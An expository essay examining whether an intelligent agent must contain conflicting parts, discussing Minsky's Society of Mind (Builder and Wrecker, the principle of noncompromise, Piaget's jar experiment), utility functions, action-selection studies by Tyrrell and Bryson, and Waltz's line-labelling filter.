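# Must an Intelligent Agent Be in Conflict with Itself? Minsky's Society of Mind and the Case for a Unified Agent

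## What counts as internal conflict, and what is claimed about it

A mind, whether a person's or a machine's, is in internal conflict when its parts support conclusions or actions that the whole cannot adopt together. The idea is old. Plato compared the soul to a charioteer with one disciplined horse and one impulsive one, and Freud described an ego and a superego that restrain an id. *The modular mind and psychiatry* traces this idea into modern theories of semi-independent "subpersonalities". Its best-known defender in artificial intelligence was Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a founder of the field, whose book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as a society of simple parts that often disagree. Minsky thought that settling these disagreements is part of intelligence. The opposing view is that conflict is a defect or a passing stage, and that a capable enough agent would not have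 it.

In 1962, Allen Newell, who had built early problem-solving programs with Herbert Simon, wrote that the problem solver should be "a single personality" that roams a goal net (the web of goals and subgoals into which a task breaks down) as an explorer roams open country, carrying one context along the whole route. Minsky came to reject this picture. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, quotes Newell's line as a summary of the conventional view within AI, and says Minsky dissented because he and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert had found that no one method was enough even for tasks that look simple. Hewitt (1976), in *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages*, started from the same sentence and proposed to supplement the single clever individual with a "society of experts". One attraction was that experts demand reasons from each other, which makes their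 justifications explicit.

Newell's sentence is advice to programmers, and it rules out less than it seems to. An explorer at a fork can find both paths attractive, but has no companion arguing for one of them.

### One person, late in the evening

Suppose Ruth wants to finish a report tonight and also wants to sleep. Ruth is an *agent*, a system that takes in information and chooses actions. If one part of her pushes for another hour of work while another part pushes for bed, those parts are *subagents*. Minsky calls the small parts of a mind "agents", which can be confusing because the whole person is an agent too.

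A *utility function* assigns each outcome a single number, and the agent acts to make that number as high as possible on average. Say that Ruth gives 7 to finishing her report on a short night's sleep, 6 to leaving it unfinished and getting a full night, and 2 to staying up and still not finishing. If she has an even chance of finishing, staying up scores 4.5 on average, so she should go to bed. If her chance is nine in ten, staying up scores 6.5, so she should work. The two options are equally good when her chance is 80%. Ruth may still feel pulled both ways, but the scores and the odds determine which option she should choose.

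Some writers include this unity in the definition of an agent. *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* defines an agent as a system that plans and acts to maximize its objective function, which is another name for such a score. That is a legitimate choice for building models, but a definition cannot show that real minds have one score.

Ruth is also a *bounded agent*: she has limited time, memory and computing power. Working out the odds properly might take until midnight and leave her less time to sleep. The right way to decide therefore depends on how much of these resources it uses. *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* reaches a similar view from experiments in which people tried to avoid virtual starvation. The participants combined rules of thumb with fuller calculation, and a procedure that is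 optimal in theory can stop being optimal once the time and effort it takes are counted.

### Four things that go by one name

*Rival interpretations of the same evidence.* Ruth's manager has written "tomorrow is fine". This may mean that the report can wait until tomorrow evening, or that the manager still expects it first thing in the morning. Both readings fit the words, but at most one is right. No goals conflict here, since every part of Ruth wants to know what the manager meant. Such a conflict can be brief and harmless. One more message ends it, and until then Ruth loses little by keeping both readings open and may avoid a mistake. The conflict lasts only if the evidence that would settle it never arrives.

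*Trade-offs between things one values.* Ruth values both sleep and a finished report, but the night is too short for both. A longer night would remove the clash without any change in Ruth. Such scarcity may last a lifetime, but each choice can be quick and harmless, and Ruth does not stop valuing sleep because she worked late once. Whether this counts as conflict is debatable. Phil Goetz (2010), in *Averaging value systems is worse than choosing one* and the discussion beneath it, treats the summing of smoothly varying preferences as ordinary optimization. He reserves the word "conflict" for cases where the rules contradict each other, as when someone tries to be both a cheek-turning Christian and a soldier.

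*Subsystems competing for control of action.* Ruth's hands can type or switch off the lamp, but not both at once. Researchers who study animals and robots call this problem action selection, which *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* defines as the task of resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives. An *arbiter*, a part or rule that decides between the competitors, may resolve the conflict, but the outcome can also emerge from the interaction of several channels that run in parallel from senses to muscles. Each contest can be over in a fraction of a second, even if the competing channels are a permanent part of the body. A contest does harm when it fails to end, as when Ruth sits at the desk until two in the morning, neither writing nor sleeping. Goetz mentions that artificial agents can also get stuck wavering between behaviours, and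 that a designer can remedy this by making the agent slower to switch away from a behaviour than it was to start it.

*Contradictory beliefs or preferences.* Ruth believes that a report takes an hour when she plans her own evening, but that the same kind of report takes three when she advises a colleague. Or she prefers sleep to the report, the report to a film, and the film to sleep. Such contradictions need not involve a struggle, so they can last for years, whereas a struggle for control of the hands could not. Ruth can also revise one of her beliefs once she notices that they conflict. Contradictions are not always harmful. Cyc, a very large database of common-sense knowledge, keeps its facts in compartments that are each internally consistent but, as Singh explains, can contradict one another. A contradiction becomes a problem when both sides of it affect the same decision, or when a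 trader exploits circular preferences to drain the agent's money, which philosophers call a money pump.

All of these can happen to one person in one evening, which is partly why a single word covers them. But showing that one of them is unavoidable does not show that the others are. Any agent with two aims and limited time will face trade-offs, but it does not follow that its beliefs must contradict each other or that it must contain rival parts.

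### From common to useful to unavoidable

The most modest claim about internal conflict is that human minds have it, and the evidence for this is good. In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg a handheld device that signalled them seven times a day for a week. At each signal, participants reported any desire they were feeling or had just felt, and rated how much it conflicted with their other goals. Of the 7,827 desires, 47% conflicted at least mildly with another goal, including 9% that conflicted strongly.

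Ruth's predicament is typical. In the same data, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, found the most conflict around desires for leisure and sleep. Across all desires, the conflicting goals were most often academic success, using time efficiently and getting things done. Nearly three quarters of the participants were university students, so people without deadlines might report less conflict. A more serious limit is that the question measured only whether people saw some reason against doing what they wanted. People could answer yes whether they faced a simple trade-off or a fight between subsystems, so their answers can't show whether they had separate subsystems at all. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* defends the view that someone torn between incompatible interests is still a single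 person, and the Würzburg figures don't contradict that.

A stronger claim is that conflict is useful to a bounded agent. The frequency of conflict does not establish this, since harmful things such as back pain are frequent too. Supporting the claim requires showing that a design with conflicting parts does at least as well as any unified design working under the same limits. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) attempt to show this mathematically in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*. They grant that conflict looks maladaptive compared with a seamless way of deciding, but argue that under natural physiological limits the best available brain can consist of parts at odds with each other. Proving that an optimal brain can contain conflict would not show that Ruth's dithering is optimal, or that every optimal brain contains conflict.

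The strongest claim is that every sufficiently intelligent agent must be in conflict with itself. No number of examples of useful conflict can prove this, and one such agent without conflict would refute it. If conflict is useful because of particular limits on memory or computation, an agent with looser limits may need it less. Defenders can correctly answer that every physical agent has limits, but they must then show that every way of allocating limited resources involves conflict, and say which of the four senses of conflict they mean. Even if the strongest claim is false, conflict could still be common in people and useful to them.

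### Three ways to do without it

People who think an intelligent agent could manage without conflict have different remedies in mind.

One way to deal with conflict is to settle it in advance. A robot builder can fix which behaviour overrides which, so that "avoid the wall" always beats "go to the charger" and the two never compete. People do something similar to themselves. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives the example of locking the refrigerator at night and putting the keys somewhere one will be too lazy to look at midnight. Some evidence suggests that self-control ordinarily works this way. Hofmann and colleagues found that people who score high on self-control reported less conflict and less resistance, though the researchers had expected that such people might resist more. Independent raters also judged the kinds of desire these people reported to be less problematic,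 which suggests that they had avoided temptation. The effect on conflict was small, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 between people one standard deviation above and below the average in self-control. Goetz points out a drawback of fixed priorities: near the point where one value takes over from another, a slight change in circumstances can produce a completely different action.

Another remedy is to suppress the conflict when it arises. In Minsky's theory, as Singh describes it, "suppressors" block harmful actions, and "censors" act earlier, on the thoughts that lead to them. In the Würzburg study, people acted on 70% of the desires they did not resist and 17% of those they did. Resisted desires were about as strong as the rest, so the gap does not come from people resisting only weak ones. Among resisted desires, people gave in to an estimated 26% of the strongest and 11% of the weakest.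 Suppression can thus produce united action fairly reliably, but the agent is still not united, because there must be a conflict before anything can suppress it, so a defender of Minsky can accept all these figures.

The most ambitious remedy is to merge all the goals into one utility function, which was the purpose of Ruth's 7, 6 and 2. Fixed priorities let one value win every time, whereas a common score lets a large gain in one value outweigh a small loss in another. A participant in the discussion of Goetz's post calls the ability to make such trade-offs a huge strength of utility functions. The method handles trade-offs well, provided that someone supplies the numbers. Ruth has to get them from somewhere, and if part of her thinks a finished report deserves a 9, she is still in conflict, now over the score instead of the action. She also still has to find out what her manager meant and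 do the arithmetic before she falls asleep. Merging the goals therefore gives an agent a single aim without settling whether a bounded agent can best pursue it with parts that disagree.

### Is the conflict real or only a description?

This last possibility raises a difficulty for both sides. According to *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, the simulated creature in most simulations of action selection has one overall objective, usually to stay alive by avoiding threats and finding what it needs. Its behaviours compete, but their competition serves that objective, so it is unclear whether "conflict" is a fact about the system or a way of describing it.

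Minsky knew that the same machinery can be described in two ways. In a passage that Singh quotes, he explains that he used "agent" for a process seen from outside and "agency" for the structure inside that produces the behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues go much further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees", and only some further principle can rule that goal out as meaningless. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and is not about internal conflict. But if they are right, whether Ruth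 is one agent making a trade-off or contains two agents in conflict depends on where the observer draws the boundaries.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This is a serious objection, but the choice of perspective need not be a matter of taste. Abel and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggest that we might choose between frames by how well they predict and explain.

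That suggestion makes the question partly empirical. Two parts can produce incompatible outputs while serving the same score, as when two readings of the manager's message both aim at the truth. Anyone able to inspect the parts could confirm that they disagree, but their aims don't clash. If their aims did clash, one part would keep pushing for its own result even where that lowered the score of the whole. Talk of warring subagents adds little if Ruth's evening goes exactly as her utility function predicts. But if she sits at the desk until two, having neither written the report nor gone to bed, the single score has missed something that the two subagents might explain.

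## Minsky's block-building child

Minsky traced his belief in such subagents to his work on a robot in the late 1960s. He and Papert, with their students at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, connected a television camera and a mechanical hand to a computer and tried to make the machine build with children's blocks. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Tricky Challenge of Making Machines That See* (1968), the system could find blocks on a table, judge their sizes, and stack them as high as they would go or sort them into piles, without step-by-step instructions. Getting that far took years, and in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalls that the tower-building program, Builder, needed hundreds of small programs besides Move, See and Grasp.

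In *Levels of Mental Activities*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) recalls that early versions of the robot tried to put a block on top of itself, or two blocks in the same place. Seeing was especially hard. Where two faces of a block have almost the same texture, the edge between them nearly vanishes from the digital picture. The team tried a dozen ways of finding edges. None worked well alone, but combinations did better, and the same was true at every later stage, from grouping edges into shapes to recognising whole objects. Even the combinations failed while information flowed only from the camera towards the final description, because nothing could correct an early mistake. The team had to add paths in the other direction, so that a guess about the object could guide the search for its edges.

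When the vision programs proved unreliable, the team also added programs that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that a block was where it appeared to be. If the camera puts a block in one spot and the fingers find nothing there, vision and touch support conclusions that cannot both be right. This conflict between interpretations of the evidence is useful because it reveals the mistake. Singh quotes the lesson Minsky drew in the book's postscript, that "only a society of different types of processes could possibly suffice".

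Another method might work even after a dozen have failed, so "only" is too strong. The lesson is also about methods rather than aims. Two edge-finders may give conflicting results about an edge, but both serve the same task. Minsky had to add something that did not come from the robot to get from this to a mind whose parts have conflicting aims.

### Builder, Wrecker and the way up

Most children like knocking towers down as well as building them, so in *Conflict*, which opens chapter 3 of the book, Minsky adds a second subagent, Wrecker, that specialises in demolition. Each subagent is a simple process that switches other processes on or off, though Minsky writes as if it had wishes. "Builder wants a taller tower" means only that Builder keeps calling for another block.

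Minsky arranges the child's mind as a tree. Eat, Play and Sleep compete at the top. Play contains Play-with-Dolls, Play-with-Blocks and Play-with-Animals, and Play-with-Blocks contains Builder and Wrecker. At first everything goes smoothly. Play is holding off Eat and Sleep, Play-with-Blocks is holding off its two rivals, and Wrecker has nothing to smash until Builder makes a tower. Builder and Wrecker come into conflict when the tower is tall enough to trigger Wrecker but not tall enough to stop Builder.

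If Wrecker had activated Builder, the simplest policy would be to let Wrecker decide. Minsky thinks it more realistic that Play-with-Blocks activated both. That makes Play-with-Blocks the natural arbiter, but he gives it no rule for judging towers. Instead, the dispute weakens Play-with-Blocks, which then loses its power to suppress Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If the dispute goes on, Play weakens too, and Eat or Sleep may take control before any agent has decided how tall the tower should be.

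Minsky generalises this into the *principle of noncompromise*: the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, until others take over. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* copies the book's wording, in which the agents formerly involved are then "dismissed".

Minsky assumes that supervisors also compete, and that any supervisor weakens when its subordinates make slow progress, whether they are quarrelling or merely incompetent. Conflict among subordinates therefore moves upward. Meanwhile the child gets hungrier and sleepier. Minsky gives no numbers, but suppose Play starts with a strength of 10 and Sleep with 4, and Sleep gains one point every ten minutes. If the game goes well, Sleep catches up after an hour. If the quarrel also weakens Play by two points every ten minutes, Sleep catches up after twenty minutes, when both stand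 at 6.

Minsky admits that the principle may seem too extreme, since good human supervisors plan ahead to avoid conflicts and try to settle quarrels locally before taking them to a superior. He replies that the smallest subagents know too little to negotiate. A later section of the book, *Internal Communication*, gives a reason. The fewer things an agent does, the less likely any of them corresponds to something another agent does, so two very simple subagents may have no common terms for bargaining.

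Builder and Wrecker come into conflict because each takes so little into account. Minsky allows that in an actual child the agencies for building and wrecking could become versatile enough to make a deal, in which Wrecker waits for one more block and gets a louder crash. A single score could settle the matter just as well. Suppose a crash is worth one point per block, and each added block has a one-in-ten chance of toppling the tower early, for no points. With five blocks up, smashing the tower now scores 5, while adding a block first scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average. The advantage of waiting shrinks with each block until, at nine blocks, both choices score 9. A child with this score would build to nine and then knock the tower down. The score leaves out the pleasure of building, but one could add points for that.

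When control does pass to Sleep, the dismissed subagents can keep working. Minsky uses this to explain why a child called to bed may kick the tower down on the way. Play no longer restrains Wrecker, and a kick takes hardly any time. Builder may carry on too, since a child can lie in bed and imagine building towers. Noncompromise settles what the body does next, but it may leave the conflict unresolved.

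The route upward is also clear only when agents are arranged in a tree, and Minsky knew that minds are not always arranged that way. See may be unable to tell whether a scene contains two blocks or three until Move shifts the one in front, but Move cannot safely shift it until See has checked the arm's path. Each then works for the other, so neither ranks above the other. Minsky does not explain how noncompromise would apply if they conflicted.

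Minsky also states the principle both as a description and as advice, which are easy to confuse. Chapter 3 describes what happens to a supervisor whose subordinates keep quarrelling. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, he advises that when two agencies are at odds, it can be wiser to disregard both and let an uninvolved one take over. The advice could be bad even if the description were true of every child.

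### Which jar has more?

The advice works best in Minsky's account of an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. An experimenter shows a child two identical jars holding the same amount of water, then pours the water from one into a taller, thinner jar while the child watches. Younger children usually say the tall jar now has more. Older children say the amounts are the same, because it is the same water.

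Minsky explains the difference with three subagents. Tall reports "more" because the water stands higher, Thin reports "less" because the column is narrower, and Confined reports "same" because no water got in or out. Younger children, he suggests, rank the three in a fixed order. Tall decides if it is active, Thin decides if it is active and Tall is not, and Confined decides otherwise. Putting height first is a sensible habit that works for comparing yourself with a cousin or sharing a drink between two matching glasses, but it fails with the jars because they differ in width.

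Minsky (1988) explains in *Papert's Principle* that older children have the same three subagents, but an administrator called Appearance now supervises Tall and Thin. Appearance reports "more" when only Tall is active, "less" when only Thin is active, and nothing when something looks both taller and thinner. When Appearance reports nothing, a second administrator, History, can answer "same" based on what Confined reports. Younger and older children therefore give different answers only when Tall and Thin conflict.

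Papert proposed this explanation in the 1960s, and Minsky named the general idea *Papert's principle*. It holds that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from new administrative ways of using what one already knows, not simply from new skills. The administrator must supervise the right subagents. If it supervised Tall and Confined instead, the jars would put those two in conflict, the administrator would produce no answer, and Thin's judgment that the tall jar has less would prevail. Minsky proposes that the mind should group subagents whose skills are most alike, as with height and width, which both concern spatial appearance.

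An earlier version of the account makes the role of conflict easier to see. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) discuss another of Piaget's experiments, in which a child agrees that there are as many eggs as egg cups until someone spreads the eggs out. A typical five-year-old then says that there are more eggs, while a typical seven-year-old says "Of course not!" Minsky and Papert imagine how a child might reach the right answer. The child first applies a spatial rule that there are more eggs because they take up more room. But another spatial rule implies that there are fewer, because they are sparser. Because these rules conflict, the child drops them and tries counting, but there are too many eggs to count. The child then considers what happened to the eggs. One historical rule gives the answer "same" because nobody added or removed an egg, and another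 gives the same answer because spreading eggs out is reversible. Since the historical rules agree, the child accepts their answer.

The conflict between extent and sparseness is useful because without it the child would have no cue that spatial rules are unreliable for this question. A designer who disabled one of the two rules to prevent the conflict would remove that warning without correcting the mistake.

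But the explanation does not require a society. In the 1971 version, a single supervising process tries the rules one after another and detects that two of them clash. Newell's lone explorer could likewise follow one signpost, find that it contradicts another, and turn back. The explanation needs methods that can give different answers and something that detects when they do. The methods don't have to push for their answers, as Wrecker pushes for a crash.

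The idea that conflict drives growth is also less clear than it first seems. In the finished arrangement, the decision passes to History when Tall and Thin clash, but this doesn't explain how the arrangement gets built. Minsky writes that the processes that assemble agents into groups must "somehow" exploit relationships among their skills. He suggests that a brain could add a layer without breaking down in the process by building the new version as a detour around the old one, and giving it control only once it can do the old one's job. He does not describe a mechanism by which repeated clashes would start this construction, though it's natural to guess that they do.

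Minsky's evidence that the skills come before the management is partly anecdotal. The psychologist Gilbert Voyat once tried the jar experiment on Minsky's five-year-old daughter Julie. She said that it looked as if one jar had more, "But you should ask my brother, Henry. He has conservation already." For Minsky, the story shows that a young child can have many of the ingredients of a judgement without having organised them. He responds similarly to the objection that very young children have some concept of quantity and can often count the eggs. If they have methods that would give the right answer and still don't use them, he argues, the case for his kind of explanation is only stronger. It would count against his explanation if children who were taught the missing rule then used it everywhere, but Minsky's impression was that they use such lessons only in situations almost exactly like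 the ones in which they learned them.

Each new layer of managers settles some conflicts in the layer below but can have conflicts of its own. Minsky has an imaginary critic ask whether a conflict between Appearance and History would paralyse the whole system. He concedes that it would, unless there are further levels and alternatives. Adults who see a quantity change when it should not, for example, can explain it by evaporation, theft or magic.

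### Instincts and ideals

Minsky returned to conflict in *The Emotion Machine*, this time between larger parts of the mind than Builder and Wrecker. In his example, Joan is crossing a street to deliver a report when she sees a car coming fast. Two of her rules apply, one for retreating and one for crossing. A mind could choose between such rules by a fixed priority, by which one worked most recently, or by chance, but Minsky thinks people often do better by predicting results. Crossing would get Joan there slightly earlier than retreating, but the car might hit her. She sprints, and afterwards she remembers her injured knee, decides that her priorities were wrong, and wonders what her friends would have thought of her.

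Minsky sorts these events into six levels, from lowest to highest: inborn reactions, learned reactions, deliberation, two kinds of reflection, and thoughts about one's values. He compares the scheme to Freud's. The instincts at the bottom correspond to the id, the ideals at the top to the superego, and the levels between them to the ego, whose main job, in Freud's view, is to resolve conflicts between instincts and ideals. Minsky adds that a person's ego may picture itself as in control while a friend or psychiatrist sees a battlefield.

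In the conflict over the tower, Builder and Wrecker compete for the same blocks at the same moment, but here Joan's ideals mostly judge what she has already done and affect what she does next time. Minsky thinks that reflection begins when ordinary methods fail, so trouble again changes which agents are in control. The comparison with Freud explains little about how the middle levels settle their conflicts.

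Minsky argues that a system as complex as the mind needs some way to manage itself, or it would skip aimlessly from one thing to the next. But if all control sat in one place, a single mistake there could ruin everything, so he prefers a mind with many ways of controlling itself. This is a good argument for having more than one arbiter. It would support conflict only if the arbiters had to disagree, and backup systems can agree most of the time.

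### What Minsky argues and what he illustrates

Much of this material illustrates a view that Minsky already holds, and he is often open about this. He introduces the idea that conflicts move upward with "I will assume". He writes that agents competing for the same resources are "likely" to get into conflicts, not that they must. Later in the book, an imaginary parent asks why Minsky's agents are always attacking one another when they could cooperate. Minsky answers that he had to begin with simple mechanisms, and that switching between alternatives is a fairly easy way to resolve a conflict, whereas cooperation and compromise require more complex interactions between agencies. So some of the fighting in chapter 3 is there because it is easier to explain than cooperation.

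Minsky also describes people growing out of some conflicts. One of the robot's problems was to avoid taking a block out of the tower to use it elsewhere in the same tower. Taking the block would set a new goal against one already achieved. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, he writes that when we are older "we learn to plan ahead to avoid such conflicts". Someone who thinks conflict is a passing stage could cite that line in support.

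Minsky comes closest to arguing that a mind must be divided in a story about himself. He was trying to concentrate on a problem but was getting bored and sleepy. He imagined that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his annoyance kept him working for a while, even though that kind of problem had never interested Challenger. Minsky asks why a mind should need such a trick, and why the part of him that wanted to work couldn't simply switch off the part that wanted to sleep.

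Minsky answers that direct control would be deadly. If Work could turn off Sleep, we would wear out our bodies, and if it could switch on Anger at will, we would fight all the time. A species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. He concludes that evolution must have removed the direct connections, so that one agency can influence another only indirectly, for example through a fantasy about Professor Challenger.

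Minsky's argument gives a reason why a mind made of narrow parts should protect some of them from the rest, even though the parts will then sometimes interfere with one another. But it assumes the mind is made of such parts. Work is dangerous because it gives weight only to work. An agent whose single score gave proper weight to rest would have no reason to abolish sleep. To rescue the argument, Minsky would have to add that no real mind can be trusted to get such a score right, so hunger and pain must always be able to influence behavior, whatever the rest of the mind has concluded. That seems plausible for animals, whose ancestors had to survive every error in the score. The book leaves open whether it holds for every intelligent system.

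Minsky also wanted to keep the parts separate because he doubted that a large, uniform neural network could learn everything a mind needs. He expected such a network to accumulate too many interconnections and become paralysed by oscillations or instabilities. He proposed alternative subsystems instead, insulated well enough that when one fails the others keep working. Today's AI models are enormous trained networks and have not become paralysed in this way, so he seems to have overestimated the danger, although a trained network may contain many partly separate mechanisms.

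A working society of mind would have been better evidence than any of these arguments. Singh remarked in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the theory, despite the book's popularity. One difficulty was that Minsky presented it in fragments and scattered the more mechanical parts through the text. He had earlier defended his high level of discussion by arguing that a detailed theory misses the point if machines that use it can't be made to think. This is a fair way to start a research programme, but it means the case for noncompromise rests on stories about children and on Minsky's own experience, since the block-building robot had no Wrecker.

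The book therefore supports the claim that if a mind consists of many specialised methods that share one body and have little information about one another, we should expect some conflict. Minsky gives decent reasons to think that human minds are like that. He does not show that every intelligent agent has to be, or that an agent of this kind could not learn to resolve most of its conflicts.

### Should an animal compromise?

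It is easier to test whether noncompromise is good advice, because researchers have built robots and simulated animals that must decide what to do next. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, proposed building a robot's controller in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors, so the robot can avoid objects even if the layers for wandering, exploring and map-making do nothing. When layers conflict, fixed wiring lets one layer replace the signals going into another or block the signals coming out. No supervisor has to weaken, because no conflict lasts. However, the designer must foresee the conflicts, and a child faces a great many in a day.

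Toby Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, looked for something more flexible. In one of his examples, an animal has good food to the west, worth 0.8, and average food and average water to the east, each worth 0.6. We can ignore the nearby predator in his example and assume that the animal is equally hungry and thirsty. If it first decides between eating and drinking, and eating wins, it will walk west, and the water will not affect its choice of direction. If both needs contribute to that choice, simple addition gives 1.2 for going east and 0.8 for going west. Tyrrell calls going east a compromise candidate because it serves both needs at once, even though going west would be better for hunger alone.

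Minsky's child decides wastefully. Play defeats Eat before Play-with-Blocks defeats Play-with-Dolls, so hunger has no influence on the choice of toy. If there were a biscuit beside the dolls, the child would still choose the blocks and miss the chance to eat it.

Joanna Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes in detail the simulated world in which Tyrrell compared several mechanisms. A small male animal has to find food and water, escape cats and birds of prey, avoid hazards such as cliffs and wandering herds, groom itself, sleep in its den and find mates. It is blind at night and misperceives most things not right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life. To check that his results did not depend on one particular set-up, Tyrrell ran the tests in four versions of the world, including one in which he tripled the noise in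 the animal's navigation and halved the map it could remember.

Tyrrell tested five designs. Four came from earlier work: Clark Hull's theory of drives, Konrad Lorenz's model of motivation as hydraulic pressure, a network by Pattie Maes in which activation spreads between behaviours, and a layered network by Rosenblatt and Payton. He recommended the fifth, his own extension of Rosenblatt and Payton's network, and considered it nearly optimal. In this design, which he calls a free-flow hierarchy, needs and perceptions send activation down through the network, and an action is chosen only at the bottom, where the one with the most support wins. He also added penalties for distant or uncertain rewards. He found that summing the inputs worked significantly less well than a rule that keeps the strongest input for an option separate from the strongest input against it, so that many weak reasons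 need not outweigh one strong one. He left out Brooks's design because he thought it too ill-defined to count as a mechanism for choosing actions.

If Tyrrell was right, an animal should consider all its needs until it acts, and a mind that excludes the losing needs at every level discards information. But Bryson then tested a rival design, called Edmund, in the same simulated world, and it outperformed Tyrrell's. Edmund monitors all its main drives, so a predator can interrupt a meal. Otherwise it attends to one drive at a time and follows that drive's plan, whose steps have a fixed order of priority. After each basic action, the drives compete again. Edmund does not consider compromise candidates. Bryson's explanation is that taking everything into account makes a controller so complicated that it is hard for either a person or natural selection to get right. Bryson helped create Edmund,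 which could have biased the comparison, but the test used Tyrrell's own version of his design.

Frederick Crabbe (2007) reportedly reached a similar conclusion by a different approach, finding that compromise brings surprisingly little benefit. A paper by Crabbe listed in *Modeling Natural Action Selection* addresses compromise with proscriptive goals, which are goals of avoiding something. Compromise would presumably be more useful there. For example, a thirsty animal that has seen a hawk can often reach water by a slightly longer path under the trees, which it would not consider if it attended only to its thirst.

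These results support Minsky's idea that an animal can do very well by letting one concern take control and ignoring the others for a while, but they do not support his idea that conflict moves upward. In Edmund, control passes to another drive when something more urgent comes up or when a plan finishes or cannot continue, and no drive loses strength through conflict among its parts.

There is also reason to doubt that it should. Imagine an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty, with food and water equally far away in opposite directions. If the deadlock weakens whatever supervises both eating and drinking, grooming may win, and the animal will groom itself while still hungry and thirsty. Minsky says that neglected needs grow stronger, so eating and drinking will soon compete again, but they may still be evenly matched. The animal would do better to choose between food and water at random.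 When two actions are nearly tied because both are good, either is better than a third that serves neither need. The jars are different, because a conflict between Tall and Thin is a sign that neither can be trusted on this question, so turning to another agent is the right response.

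## A computer reading a line drawing

The block-building robot needed many ways of finding edges partly because its camera pictures were poor, but even a computer given a perfect line drawing of some blocks has to work out which solid objects the drawing shows. Each line can mean several things. It may be a convex edge, like the outer edge of a table top, or a concave one, like the line where a wall meets the floor. It may also be an outline, where a near surface ends and hides whatever lies behind it. The near surface may be on either side of an outline, so each line has four possible labels, and a small patch of the drawing rarely shows which is right.

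A cube drawn with three faces showing has nine lines, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, ways to label it. Hardly any of them describe a possible object. Around 1970, David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain independently worked out which labels can occur together where lines meet. They assumed that exactly three flat faces meet at each corner, and they left out shadows and cracks. Varley (2005), in *Problems For Line Labelling*, gives their counts:

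| Junction | Shape | Conceivable labellings | Legal labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | two lines meet | 16 | 6 |
| Arrow | three lines, with one angle over 180° | 64 | 3 |
| Fork | three lines, with every angle under 180° | 64 | 5 |
| T | one line ends partway along another | 64 | 4 |

The T is the easiest to understand. Its crossbar is the outline of a near surface, and its stem is an edge that disappears behind that surface. The crossbar can have only one label, but the stem can have any of the four.

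An L junction has six legal readings, and nothing at the junction itself favours one of them. A further rule, that a line must have the same label at both ends, narrows the choice. *How to See a Simple World* (Mackworth, 1975) uses this rule to explain why SEE, a program Adolfo Guzman wrote at MIT in the 1960s, worked as well as it did. At each junction, SEE placed "links" between regions that probably belonged to the same object, and it generally joined two regions only if it found two links between them. Mackworth notes that a link is in effect a guess that the line between two regions is convex, so requiring two links amounts to requiring the same guess at both ends of the line. If only one end supports the guess, there is a conflict, and the program needs a rule of thumb to settle it. Minsky and Papert describe one such rule, by which a T junction could cancel a link produced by a neighbouring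 junction, because a T usually marks where one object passes behind another.

### Filtering a cube

David Waltz, a doctoral student at MIT, found a more systematic method, described in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (1972). He originally planned a tree search, in which a program guesses a reading for one junction, moves on to the next, and backs up when it gets stuck. But his enlarged set of labels allowed almost 3,000 readings of a fork, so he first wrote a filter to reduce the number. The filter discards any reading of a junction that has no matching reading at a neighbouring junction. Each removal may leave another reading without a match, so the program repeats the check until it can discard nothing more.

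The cube is a good example to try this on, using only the four simple labels. Its outer boundary is a hexagon whose corners alternate between arrows and Ls. Three lines run from a fork in the middle to the arrows, forming their shafts. At the start, the fork has five possible readings, each arrow has three and each L has six.

An arrow's shaft can be convex or concave but never an outline. Three of the fork's five readings include outlines, so the filter discards them, leaving "all convex" and "all concave". The filter also discards three of an L's six readings, in which the surface inside the angle lies behind the surface outside it, as at the corner of a hole. At an arrow, a line can be an outline only if the inside surface is in front, so these readings have no match.

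None of the remaining L readings contains a convex line, which rules out the arrow reading with two convex outer lines. That was the only arrow reading with a concave shaft, so all three shafts must be convex. The fork therefore can't be all concave, which leaves it with a single reading.

When the filter stops, the three inner lines must be convex, but each of the six outer lines could still be an outline or a concave edge. The drawing fits four complete readings, in which the cube is floating in space, standing on a floor, or stuck to either of two walls. If someone tells the program that the area around the cube is background some way behind it, only the floating cube is left. *Waltz labelling algorithm*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, also shows a drawing with four consistent labellings, which correspond to different objects and backgrounds.

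Each junction in this procedure has a list of possible readings, none of them preferred. The lists partly conflict because they contain readings that cannot go together. This conflict disappears as the lists shrink, without any contest between the junctions or an arbiter to rank them.

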